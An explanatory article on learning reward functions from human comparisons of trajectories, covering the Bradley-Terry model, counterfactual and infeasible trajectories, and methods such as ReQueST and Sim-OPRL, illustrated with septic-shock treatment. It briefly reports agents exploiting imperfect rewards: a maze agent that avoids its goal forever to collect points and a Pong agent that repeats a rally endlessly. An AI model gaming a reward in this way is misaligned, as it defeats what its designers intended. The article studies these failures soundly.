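# Can people reliably compare trajectories that never happened or could not happen?

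## How comparisons of trajectories teach a machine what people want

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program on people's comparisons. A person picks the better of two courses of events, and an algorithm estimates from many such choices what people value. The best-known use is fine-tuning chatbots. Researchers have also proposed using these methods in medicine, where a physician might answer a question like this:

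A patient weighing 70 kg comes into intensive care with septic shock. Mean arterial pressure is 52 mm Hg, and blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, is 4.5 mmol/L. The physician sees two versions of the next 48 hours:

- Course 1: 2.1 litres of intravenous fluid in the first three hours, then very little. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, runs from hour 4 to hour 36. The pressure is above 65 mm Hg from hour 8 onwards.
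- Course 2: the same 2.1 litres, then another 3 litres by hour 12. Norepinephrine runs from hour 12 to hour 36. The pressure is above 65 mm Hg from hour 16 onwards.

The physician is asked which course is better, although neither happened. The patient is fictional too, but the treatment is ordinary. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection, and in septic shock fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40%. The adult guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours (2.1 litres for this patient), recommend norepinephrine as the first drug and set an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg. If circulation is still poor after that much fluid, the guidelines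 allow either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more, based on low-certainty evidence, so the physician cannot simply look up which course is better.

### States, actions and rewards

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) set up a learning problem of this kind in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, using the records of 25,370 real stays in intensive care. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks. The *state* in a block is a list of 48 variables, among them age, heart rate, lactate and urine output. The *action* is the treatment in that block, which combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of blood-pressure drugs, giving 25 possible actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, which here runs from at most 24 hours before sepsis is diagnosed to 48 hours after.

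The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In a simulator, somebody has written this rule down. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, in which antibiotics bring a high heart rate back to normal with probability 0.5, and taking a patient off the ventilator makes a normal oxygen saturation low with probability 0.1. Nobody has such a rule for a real ward, but researchers can fit an approximation, called a *learned dynamics model*, to recorded stays and use it to generate new trajectories.

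A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A physician's habits amount to a policy, as does a program that recommends doses. A *reward* is a number attached to a state and an action, higher when things are going better, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers at Imperial College London used it to build the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system that recommends treatment for sepsis.

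All of this needs a reward function, which somebody has to supply. A common choice in sepsis research is to give every block a reward of zero except the last, which gets a fixed bonus if the patient lives and an equal penalty if the patient dies. This is simple, but as Tan and colleagues point out, it treats a survivor who goes home well the same as one who leaves with lasting organ damage. Researchers have tried adding points for falling lactate or better vital signs. Each addition is a guess about how much one thing is worth relative to another, and different guesses can produce quite different policies.

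Asking people for the numbers directly does not work well either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the basis for much of the current practice, reports that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A physician may have no idea whether Course 1 deserves 7 points or 70 and still be fairly sure that it is better than Course 2.

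### From returns to answers

To learn rewards from comparisons, an algorithm needs a link between the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R(1) − R(2))

R(1) and R(2) are the returns of the two trajectories. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and the probability of preferring the trajectory with the higher return approaches 1 as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues compare the model with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

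Suppose a crude reward function captures what a physician cares about: one point for each four-hour block that ends with the pressure above 65, minus half a point for each block on norepinephrine. Two days make twelve blocks. Course 1 has eleven blocks that end above 65 and eight on the drug, so its return is 11 − 4 = 7. Course 2 has nine and six, so its return is 9 − 3 = 6. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the physician picks Course 1 about 73% of the time. If the pressure in Course 2 had stayed low until hour 24, with the same drug treatment, its return would be 7 − 3 = 4. The gap would then be 3, and the predicted share would be about 95%.

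| Gap between returns | Probability of choosing the better trajectory | The same, if one answer in ten is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

The right-hand column applies a correction from Christiano and colleagues. For every pair of clips, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. The corrected probability can therefore never exceed 95%.

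The formula contains only the difference between the returns, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions for trajectories of equal length. It can, however, change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a small maze in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal. Adding two points to every step leaves those predictions unchanged, but the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever and collect the points.

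In the formula, the size of a gap also depends on how consistent the answers are. If physicians split 73 to 27 over a pair, the fitted gap is about 1. If they split evenly, the gap is 0, whether they found the two courses equally good or guessed because they couldn't understand either.

### Fitting the reward model and training the policy

Nobody knows the physician's reward function in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the answers. A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. It starts with arbitrary settings. For each pair in the data, the algorithm adds up the model's numbers along each trajectory and puts the two sums into the formula, which gives a probability for the answer the person gave. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the chosen trajectory 73%, the penalty is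 0.31, and if it gave 95%, the penalty is 0.05. If the person had picked the other trajectory, the penalties would be about 1.3 and 3, so the model is penalized more for a mistake when it was more confident. The algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole set of answers.

The person judges whole trajectories, but the machine learns a score for each step. It can do this because similar steps appear in many different pairs. If trajectories with long periods of low pressure keep losing comparisons, the machine learns to give low pressure a low reward, even though no one rated low pressure directly.

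Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare instead of choosing one. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left pairs marked as impossible to compare out of the data.

The last step is to train a policy on the reward model as if its outputs were the true rewards. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time. An agent (the program that acts) moved a simulated robot or played an Atari game and improved its policy using the current reward model. People compared clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The reward model was refitted to all the answers so far. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour.

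The timing of the questions also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. As a policy trains, it reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, where the reward model has no human answers to learn from.

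Tan and colleagues took the same steps with sepsis, but used a language model's scores in place of clinicians' comparisons because clinicians' time is expensive. The model read the discharge summary of each stay and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5, and a course with a higher score was treated as preferred to one with a lower score. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries as a check, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The policy trained on the resulting rewards was as strongly associated with mortality as policies trained on survival, and more strongly associated with days free of organ support. These associations come from old records, and no patient received the policy's treatment.

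### Where the trajectories come from

The trajectories in a comparison are usually either recordings, like the hospital stays that Tan and colleagues used, or generated by an agent acting in its environment, as with the robots and the Atari games. Even when a robot is simulated, every clip shows something that happened in the simulator, under the same rules that apply to the finished policy.

In intensive care, it would be dangerous to let a program experiment with doses, and the recordings contain only what physicians chose to do. Some methods therefore generate the trajectories to compare. Pace and colleagues train a dynamics model on recorded episodes, run candidate policies inside it, and present pairs of the resulting trajectories for comparison. The two courses at the start of this section could have come from such a model. A generated course may be one that no real patient could go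 through, because the model can be wrong about what follows a treatment, especially where the records are sparse. Pace and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by steering their policies away from regions where the model is uncertain.

### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula, used in this way, explains each answer by the two returns and random error, so any other influence is mistaken for one of these. The assumption that nothing else matters is already doubtful for trajectories that did happen. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the car that scrapes loses points within its clip, so the formula predicts that people will tend to prefer the car that is about to crash. Most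 people would presumably choose the other one. Knox and colleagues also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. How far each clip departed from the best available decisions explained these preferences better than the sum of its rewards did.

A labeller's choice also depends on their beliefs about how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One trajectory moves the robot one step left, away from the treasure, and the other moves it two steps towards the treasure. A labeller who thinks the left edge of the grid is a dead end will prefer the two steps, while one who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer the single step. Both labellers want the same thing, but they choose differently because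 they disagree about the dynamics.

A physician's beliefs about patients apply when she compares two recorded stays, but they may not apply to a generated course. Suppose that in Course 1 the lactate had fallen from 4.5 to normal within ten minutes. The physician might accept the numbers and prefer that course, suspect a faulty measurement and discount it, or give up and guess. In each case, the algorithm receives a vote for one trajectory or the other and fits a reward to it in the same way.

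The results of Pace and colleagues cannot show whether people's comparisons remain reliable, and still express what they want, when a trajectory never happened or could not happen. Their method is meant for human experts, but in the experiments a program supplied every label using the true reward function, and it could add up the rewards of an impossible trajectory as easily as those of a real one.

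## Hypothetical, counterfactual and infeasible trajectories told apart

A hypothetical trajectory is one that nobody recorded from real events. The term covers both an ordinary drive that no one took and a car passing through a wall, so the table separates five cases. In it, "true dynamics" means the rules of the world in which the trained policy will act. For a robot that exists only in a simulator, those are the simulator's rules.

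| Case | Definition | Sepsis patient | Driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The states and actions come from a real episode | A past stay in intensive care | Dashcam footage |
| Unrecorded but feasible | Nobody recorded it, but the true dynamics allow every step | An invented patient who receives fluid and norepinephrine and improves over eight hours | An ordinary left turn generated by a simulator |
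| Counterfactual | How one recorded episode would have gone under different actions, with the same chance events | How a particular patient would have fared with norepinephrine four hours earlier | How a recorded near miss would have ended if the driver had braked a second sooner |
| Infeasible | The true dynamics do not allow at least one step | A patient recovers after dying | A car passes through a brick wall undamaged |
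| Unreadable | The labeller cannot tell what the trajectory depicts | Columns of numbers without names or units | Frames too blurred to show where the road is |

Whether a trajectory is unreadable depends on the labeller and the display as well as on the trajectory. A physician can find a recorded stay clear when someone with no medical training finds it unreadable. The other four labels describe the trajectory itself, but they do little to help interpret an answer if the labeller couldn't make out what was on the screen.

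### A test for infeasibility

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, define a path as a sequence in which the first state and every later step have a probability above zero. An infeasible trajectory breaks this rule. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A trajectory is infeasible if, for at least one step t,

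max over a of P(s(t+1) | s(t), a) = 0

This means that no available action could have produced that step. The maximum is taken over all actions because the display may not show which action was taken. For example, a video of a car shows its movement but not the pedals. If the display does show the action, the step must be possible under that action. A car that turns left while the steering wheel is captioned as hard right fails this stricter test, although it could have turned left with the wheel in another position.

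The test applies to single steps because any long trajectory is improbable as a whole. If each of twelve steps is as uncertain as a coin toss, each possible sequence has a probability of 1 in 4,096, yet one of them must occur.

Transition probabilities of exactly zero are common in simulators with a finite list of states, but rarer where states vary continuously and chance plays a part. A standard model of such dynamics is a bell curve around the expected next state, and a bell curve never reaches zero. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) used one for an agent that crosses a unit square at no more than 0.01 per step, but its queries could show the agent jumping from one corner to any other point in a single step. If the curve's standard deviation were also 0.01, a jump to the opposite corner would be less likely than the expected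 step by a factor of more than 10^4000, but it would still count as feasible under the formal test because its probability is above zero.

Infeasibility then becomes a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off that is too high excludes events that can happen. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses a sepsis simulation in which the rarest possible step has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly rule out that step. A cut-off applied to each step separately can also let through a very unlikely trajectory, such as one with twelve 1-in-100 events in a row.

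On a real ward, researchers can apply the test only approximately, using physiological knowledge and a learned model.

### Impossible for whom, and from where

The result of the test depends on the actions and starting state used. Physical law rules out some steps, such as the car passing through the wall, for every agent. Other steps are impossible only for particular agents. An ordinary car cannot slide sideways into a parking space, but a robot whose wheels roll in every direction can. A hospital can operate to drain an abscess, but a policy limited to fluids and blood-pressure drugs, like the one Tan and colleagues trained, could not choose that treatment.

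A step can also be impossible only because of the state it starts from. A stopped car cannot be doing 100 km/h one second later, though a car already doing 95 can. The jump across the square is impossible in the same way, since the agent could reach the far corner in enough small steps. A policy may therefore reach the state at the end of such a jump, but it will never reach one in which a car is halfway through a wall.

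### When the learned model is wrong

A learned dynamics model can generate impossible steps. It can also give possible steps the wrong probabilities, so that, for example, patients in its generated trajectories recover too often. Each recovery looks normal, so a labeller who sees only one cannot detect the error.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built a case where a feasible action leads to a wrong result that looks plausible. They simulated 1,000 patients with four vital signs, then fitted a dynamics model to the records without blood glucose, one of the four, or diabetes status. The simulator discharges a patient only when all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. Because the model included only the other three vital signs, it predicted a high chance of discharge whenever those three were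 normal and treatment stopped. For one patient who had died, it generated five alternative courses, all ending in discharge. In them, treatment stopped although the patient's recorded glucose was dangerously low.

The effect on the learned policy was large. Outcomes were scored on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the model predicted an average score of 0.81 for the policy trained on it, but that policy scored −0.27 in the simulator. The policy that had produced the records scored 0.31 in the simulator.

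The feasibility test catches this error only if the state includes glucose, because discharge while glucose is low then has probability zero. If glucose is left out, the same step looks likely. A physician who sees only the three vital signs in the model cannot spot the problem either, which is one reason Oberst and Sontag suggest that clinicians review such trajectories alongside the patient's chart.

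### What makes a trajectory counterfactual

Suppose that Course 1 of the septic-shock patient had been recorded and a dynamics model had generated Course 2 from the same start. A physician could not conclude from the shared start that Course 2 shows what would have happened to that patient with more fluid and later norepinephrine. A patient's response depends partly on chance, and an ordinary simulation draws new chance events for every course. In the strict sense, a counterfactual keeps the chance events of the recorded episode and changes only the actions. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any prediction about an untried treatment.

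To hold chance fixed, one has to separate it from everything else. A *structural causal model* does this by writing each next state as

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t))

where S is the state, A is the action and U stands for everything left to chance. Once U is known, the function f gives a single result. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, set out the procedure: infer values of U that fit the recorded episode, hold them fixed, change the policy and run the model again. The record usually narrows U down without determining it, so one episode can have several counterfactual courses.

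If the actions first differ at hour 8, the recorded and counterfactual courses are identical until then. A newly simulated course may differ from the record much earlier, even under the same treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis et al., 2021) presents a method that looks for a better course that changes no more than a chosen number of the recorded actions.

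### A worked example

Oberst and Sontag use a particular form of f, the *Gumbel-max* model. For each possible next state j, it draws a random bonus, g(j) = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The next state is the one with the highest score, log p(j) + g(j), where p(j) is the state's probability under the chosen action. The model therefore selects each state j with probability p(j).

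In this example, one block of treatment has four possible results for blood pressure, and the recorded result is no change. The probabilities for the two treatments come from an abstract example by Oberst and Sontag, the clinical labels are invented, and the last column follows from the Gumbel-max formula.

| Result | Treatment given | Other treatment, fresh simulation | Other treatment, counterfactual |
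|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Pressure unchanged (recorded) | 25% | 25% | 77% |
| Pressure rises but stays below 65 | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Pressure rises above 65 | 20% | 50% | 23% |

To obtain the last column, a program draws many sets of four bonuses and keeps only those in which "unchanged" wins under the treatment given. One such set is 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Adding the logarithm of each outcome's probability to its bonus gives scores of −1.29, −0.49, −0.90 and −1.01, so "unchanged" wins, as in the record.

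The program then keeps the bonuses and switches to the probabilities of the other treatment. "Unchanged" is as likely as before, so its score stays at −0.49. "Above 65" rises from 20% to 50%, which adds log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, to its score. Its new score of −0.09 is the highest, so in this draw the other treatment would have raised the pressure above 65. If its bonus had been −0.5 instead of 0.6, its new score would have been −1.19 and the pressure would have stayed the same. "Below 65" is less likely than before, so its score drops and can never exceed that of "unchanged". Across all the sets of bonuses that fit the record, "above 65" has the highest score in 3 out of 13, or 23%.

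A fresh simulation gives 50% for the same result because it describes any patient in that starting state. The counterfactual describes the patient whose pressure did not move, which is evidence that chance did not favour a rise. Averaging the counterfactual percentages over all the results that might have been recorded, weighted by their probability, gives 50% again.

The 23% also depends on the choice of f, which data cannot determine. Oberst and Sontag show this with another mechanism with the same probabilities. It draws one number between 0 and 1 and gives each result an interval as wide as its probability. With the intervals in the order of the table, "unchanged" covers 0.25 to 0.5 under the treatment given. Under the other treatment, the same numbers fall in the interval for "below 65", so the counterfactual is certain to be a rise that stays below 65. If the last two intervals swap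 places, the counterfactual is certain to be a rise above 65.

Gumbel-max rules out the first of these answers because it lets a result replace the recorded one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the recorded result's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. Lally and colleagues (2025) keep this requirement and add that observing a result cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that a result that could have occurred but didn't cannot become more likely. They then calculate the range of answers across all the mechanisms that remain. In the example, their formulas give a range of 0 to 50% for the chance of a pressure above 65.

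Their 2026 paper also accounts for the uncertainty from estimating the probabilities with limited data. A change of dose that saves a patient under the best estimate may fail under another model that fits the records equally well. In Frozen Lake, a small grid game, policies that relied on Gumbel-max alone had an average worst-case value of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for policies that allowed for the whole range of mechanisms. A labeller who sees a single counterfactual trajectory is therefore seeing one of several that the data allow.

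### Three hard cases

In the earlier example of a patient whose lactate falls to normal within ten minutes, a fall from 4.5 to 2 mmol/L would require the level to halve about every eight and a half minutes. If physiology does not allow that under any treatment, the trajectory is infeasible, although a lactate of 2 is an ordinary level to reach more slowly. In practice there is no exact speed at which the probability becomes zero, so experts would have to set a limit. The time between readings also matters, because the same fall over four hours could simply be a good response to treatment. If the ten-minute fall appears in a real record, the likely explanation is that a faulty measurement or a mixed-up sample produced a path the patient's lactate never followed.

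A real recording with missing frames can look exactly like an infeasible trajectory, so the labeller needs to know how much time passes between frames. If a car moves ten metres from one frame to the next, its speed is 1,080 km/h at 30 frames per second, which is impossible for an ordinary car, but only 36 km/h at one frame per second.

In a trolley dilemma, a runaway vehicle will hit several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Reddy and colleagues use it as an example of a situation that rarely occurs but in which a person's choice reveals a lot about their values. The trajectory is feasible because only the starting situation is rare, and every later step follows ordinary physics. A learned dynamics model may still handle it badly, since the records it learns from contain few or no such situations. The philosophical version also stipulates that the deaths are certain,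 which is a claim about the dynamics. On a real track, the people might jump clear.

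## Why learning algorithms ask about trajectories that never happened

Hospitals have records of many thousands of intensive care stays, and self-driving car companies have years of footage. Researchers have three main reasons to generate new trajectories for people to judge instead of taking them from such records.

One reason is safety. If every clip must show a real event, an algorithm can learn how bad a crash is only after one happens. A generated trajectory can show a crash that never happened. Collecting data to train the dynamics model may still be dangerous, however. Reddy and colleagues fitted theirs to recordings of an agent acting at random, and such an agent may enter unsafe states. They point out that the same model can be reused for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations by experts or examples of past failures could replace the random behaviour.

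Recordings can also lack the comparison needed to settle a question. Pace and colleagues give a toy example with five states, one of which carries a penalty. Some recordings run from the start through a central state to the penalized one, and the others run from the penalized state through the centre to a third state. Since every recording includes the penalty, it largely cancels out of R(1) − R(2), whichever two a person compares. A learned dynamics model can join the first step of one recording to the last step of another to make a path that avoids the penalty. The algorithm needed about 4 answers to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale when the queries used generated paths, and about 30 when they used only recordings.

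Finally, people have limited time to answer questions, and an algorithm learns more from some answers than from others. A comparison of two trajectories yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*. Telling 1,000 candidate reward functions apart therefore takes at least ten answers, and the algorithm may learn nothing from a badly chosen question. An algorithm that builds its own trajectories has far more questions to choose from than one limited to recordings.

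In medicine, privacy is another reason to use invented data. Hospitals restrict access to patients' records, so Pace and colleagues suggest that experts could judge synthetic trajectories instead.

### Labels for imagined states

Reddy and colleagues call their method ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Its labeller does not compare pairs. The method shows one trajectory at a time, and the labeller marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It works as follows:

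1. An agent acts at random in a training environment. The researchers fit a generative model to the recordings, which gives the probability of each starting state and of each next state.
2. Several copies of the reward model learn from the labels collected so far, beginning with a few labelled demonstrations. The copies start from different random settings, so they disagree where the labels say little.
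3. An optimizer constructs four new trajectories, one for each of the objectives in the table below.
4. The labeller marks the steps of these trajectories, the reward models train again, and the cycle repeats until the labeller is satisfied with what they have learned.
5. An agent plans its actions using the reward model and the dynamics model.

| What the query maximizes | Purpose | Example from a car-racing game |
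|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the reward models | To get labels that are likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | To find behaviour that the model wrongly scores as good | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | To add unsafe examples, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
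| Distance from trajectories already labelled | To cover a wide range of behaviour early on | The car stands still |

The navigation task on the unit square shows why it helps to ask about behaviour that the reward model rates highly. The agent should reach a goal in the lower left and avoid a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner in training and in the upper right corner in the test. The demonstrations contained neutral states near the lower left corner and good states a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. The early reward model extrapolated from these that moving even further up and to the right would also be good. The first queries that maximized predicted reward therefore showed the agent in the upper right corner, and the labeller marked them as neutral. An agent trained before this correction would have headed for states that the model wrongly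 rated as good.

ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state in the test data, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two methods that used only real trajectories from the training environment. Neither learned to recognize a single unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Their training trajectories hardly ever reached the trap, because 1,000 steps in random directions, each no longer than 0.01, typically take the agent no more than about 0.3 from its starting point.

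### Realism against information

To construct each query, ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) is the trajectory's score on one of the four objectives, and p(τ) is its probability under the generative model. The researchers set λ to zero or any positive number. When λ is zero, only the objective matters, so the query may contain steps the dynamics do not allow. The larger λ is, the higher an improbable trajectory must score on the objective to be chosen. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for a stricter procedure in which the optimizer sets only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model generates the later states.

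In the navigation task they set λ to zero, which produced the jumps from the starting corner to any point in the square. A small λ would have prevented the longest ones. With the same bell curve as before, the log probability of a jump to the opposite corner is about 9,900 lower than that of the largest ordinary step in that direction. With λ at 0.001, the jump would lose almost 10 points, far more than it could gain from the disagreement objective, which cannot exceed 1.1 with three possible labels.

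The labeller in this task was a program that checked only whether the jump ended in the goal, the trap or neither. The query therefore effectively tested whether a certain place was safe, and the impossible movement did not affect the answer.

The best λ differed across the three tasks:

- **Handwritten digits.** The program had to name the digit in a generated image. Only the digits 5 to 9 appeared in the training environment, and only 0 to 4 in the test. An intermediate λ did best. The generative model had an advantage here, because the researchers had trained it on all ten digits.
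- **Navigation.** Zero worked and infinity did not. The researchers tried only these two values and had designed the task to produce this result, as a check that the method behaved as expected.
- **Car racing.** Infinity did best. Training and test conditions were the same, and the states were images of 64 by 64 pixels.

In the racing game, the optimizer at first produced trajectories that Reddy and colleagues describe as incomprehensible, even when λ was high. They then required each query to start from a real recorded state and each next state to be a blend of five predictions from the dynamics model. These restrictions made the queries easier to understand, but at λ = 0 they still looked less realistic, and the one that maximized novelty headed for the white void beyond the edge of the map. Human labellers had a similar problem in 1992 with computer-generated images of handwritten digits.

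Reddy and colleagues suggest that realistic queries suit the racing game partly because people may struggle to interpret unrealistic ones. Their experiments can't confirm this because a program supplied every label. If unrealistic queries do confuse people, the best λ for a human labeller could be higher than the best λ in any of these experiments.

### When real trajectories do as well

When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under the training conditions, ReQueST's hypothetical queries did no better than the methods that used real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. In those two tasks, ReQueST's advantage came from reaching states that the training environment rarely or never produced, and it disappeared when the test did not involve those states.

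The racing game is an exception. ReQueST beat the other methods there even though training and test conditions were identical. The real clips were too alike and rarely showed the car off the road, so the reward models trained on them could not reliably tell good driving from bad. Removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance in this game more than removing any of the other three objectives.

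Choosing the queries also helped in itself. ReQueST learned faster on the digits and in navigation than a method that drew trajectories at random from the same generative model, and it performed much better in the racing game.

Each of these results comes from three runs. Reddy and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to judge trajectories meaningfully in complex, long-term tasks, such as a sequence of drug treatments.

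### Simulated patients for comparison

Pace and colleagues call their method Sim-OPRL (Simulated Offline Preference-based Reward Learning). It returns to comparisons of pairs:

1. Five dynamics models learn from different samples of the recorded episodes. Where their predictions differ, the method treats the dynamics as uncertain.
2. Five reward models learn from the answers collected so far.
3. For each reward model, the algorithm finds the policy that earns the most inside the learned dynamics, after subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain.
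4. It runs each of these policies ten times in the learned dynamics and selects the two trajectories whose comparison divides the reward models most.
5. The labeller says which trajectory is better. The reward models train again, and the process repeats from step 3.
6. The final policy maximizes the average predicted reward, minus penalties for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the reward.

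The method is pessimistic about dynamics, because it assumes the worst about treatments whose effects are unclear from the records. It is optimistic about reward when choosing questions, because it asks about any policy that could be the best under one of the reward models. When the researchers removed the dynamics penalty from the rollouts in their toy example, performance fell because some of the questions were about regions where the model's predictions were poor anyway.

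The penalty depends on disagreement among the five models, so it cannot correct a mistake they all share. In Oberst and Sontag's example, the records left out blood glucose, so five models fitted to those records could all wrongly predict that the patient was ready for discharge.

The next table shows how many answers three methods needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over six runs. All three methods choose their questions actively, but the method in the last column can also act in the true environment, which would not be an option on a ward.

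| Task | Pairs of recordings | Rollouts in a learned model (Sim-OPRL) | Rollouts in the true environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Small grid | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| Running robot | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

In the sepsis simulator, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many answers as the method that used recordings, compared with 70 to 77% as many in the grid, the maze and the robot task. The sepsis model was also trained on good data, 10,000 episodes from a policy that was close to optimal.

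### What the guarantee assumes

Pace and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. With the slowly growing factors collected into a and b, their Theorem 6.1 states that, with high probability,

shortfall ≤ H · R_max · C · √(a / N_o) + 2κ · √(b / N_p)

The first term covers errors in the dynamics model. N_o is the number of recorded steps, H is the length of an episode and R_max is the largest possible return. C is large if the best policy leads to situations that are rare in the records. The second term covers errors in the reward model. N_p is the number of answers, so halving this term takes roughly four times as many answers.

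The factor κ reflects how hard it is to tell one large gap between returns from another. Gaps of 3 and 5, for example, give predicted shares of 95% and 99%, so it takes many answers to distinguish them. κ is about 5 if returns can differ by at most 1, about 22 if they can differ by at most 3, and about 150 if they can differ by at most 5.

For queries that use recordings, the second term has an extra factor, which is large when the recorded pairs contain little information about the best policy. Sim-OPRL removes this factor by generating its own pairs. The two terms also interact, because larger errors in the dynamics leave less room for errors in the reward model. Suppose the target is a shortfall of 20 points and errors in the dynamics account for 10 of them. If those errors grew to 15 points, only 5 would be left for the reward model's errors instead of 10, and the algorithm would need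 about four times as many answers.

The second term depends on the assumption about people. The algorithm keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers reasonably well, and the proof requires the true one to be in that set. To show that it is, Pace and colleagues compare how probable the answers are under the true reward function and under another one. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards, the other function is unlikely to fit them much better. In Sim-OPRL, the answers are about simulated rollouts, so the theorem assumes that people judge a rollout by the same reward function as a real trajectory, with no error beyond the randomness in the formula, even if the rollout could never happen.

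Suppose the true gap in return between two generated courses is 1, so physicians should prefer the first 73% of the time. They cannot make sense of the courses, so they guess, and 100 answers split evenly. Those answers are about 160,000 times more probable under a rival reward function that gives both courses the same return than under the true one. The algorithm could then exclude the true reward function from its set, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

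The formula treats the two problems separately. A poor dynamics model increases the first term, but the theorem does not account for the fact that such a model may also make the answers worse.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Research on choosing informative questions began with trajectories that a robot could carry out. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues proposed *volume removal*. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and each answer reduces the weight of the reward functions that predicted a different answer. The algorithm picks the question expected to remove the most weight. In practice, this is a question where it considers both answers equally likely.

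Bıyık and colleagues show that this rule gives the highest possible score to a query with two identical trajectories, because each answer has a probability of one half, even though the answer provides no information. Nearly identical trajectories are also a problem. Suppose a self-driving car has learned only that its passenger wants to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. A query comparing 24.9 and 25.1 mph would split that range in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 20 and 30 mph splits the range at the same point and is much easier for most people to answer.

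Their alternative, *information gain*, subtracts the person's uncertainty from the algorithm's:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose a passenger cares mainly about either speed or comfort, and the algorithm assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Query A shows two almost identical rides. Query B shows a fast, rough ride and a slow, smooth one.

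| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a passenger who values speed picks the first ride | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that a passenger who values comfort picks the first ride | 50% | 5% |
| The algorithm's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The passenger's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
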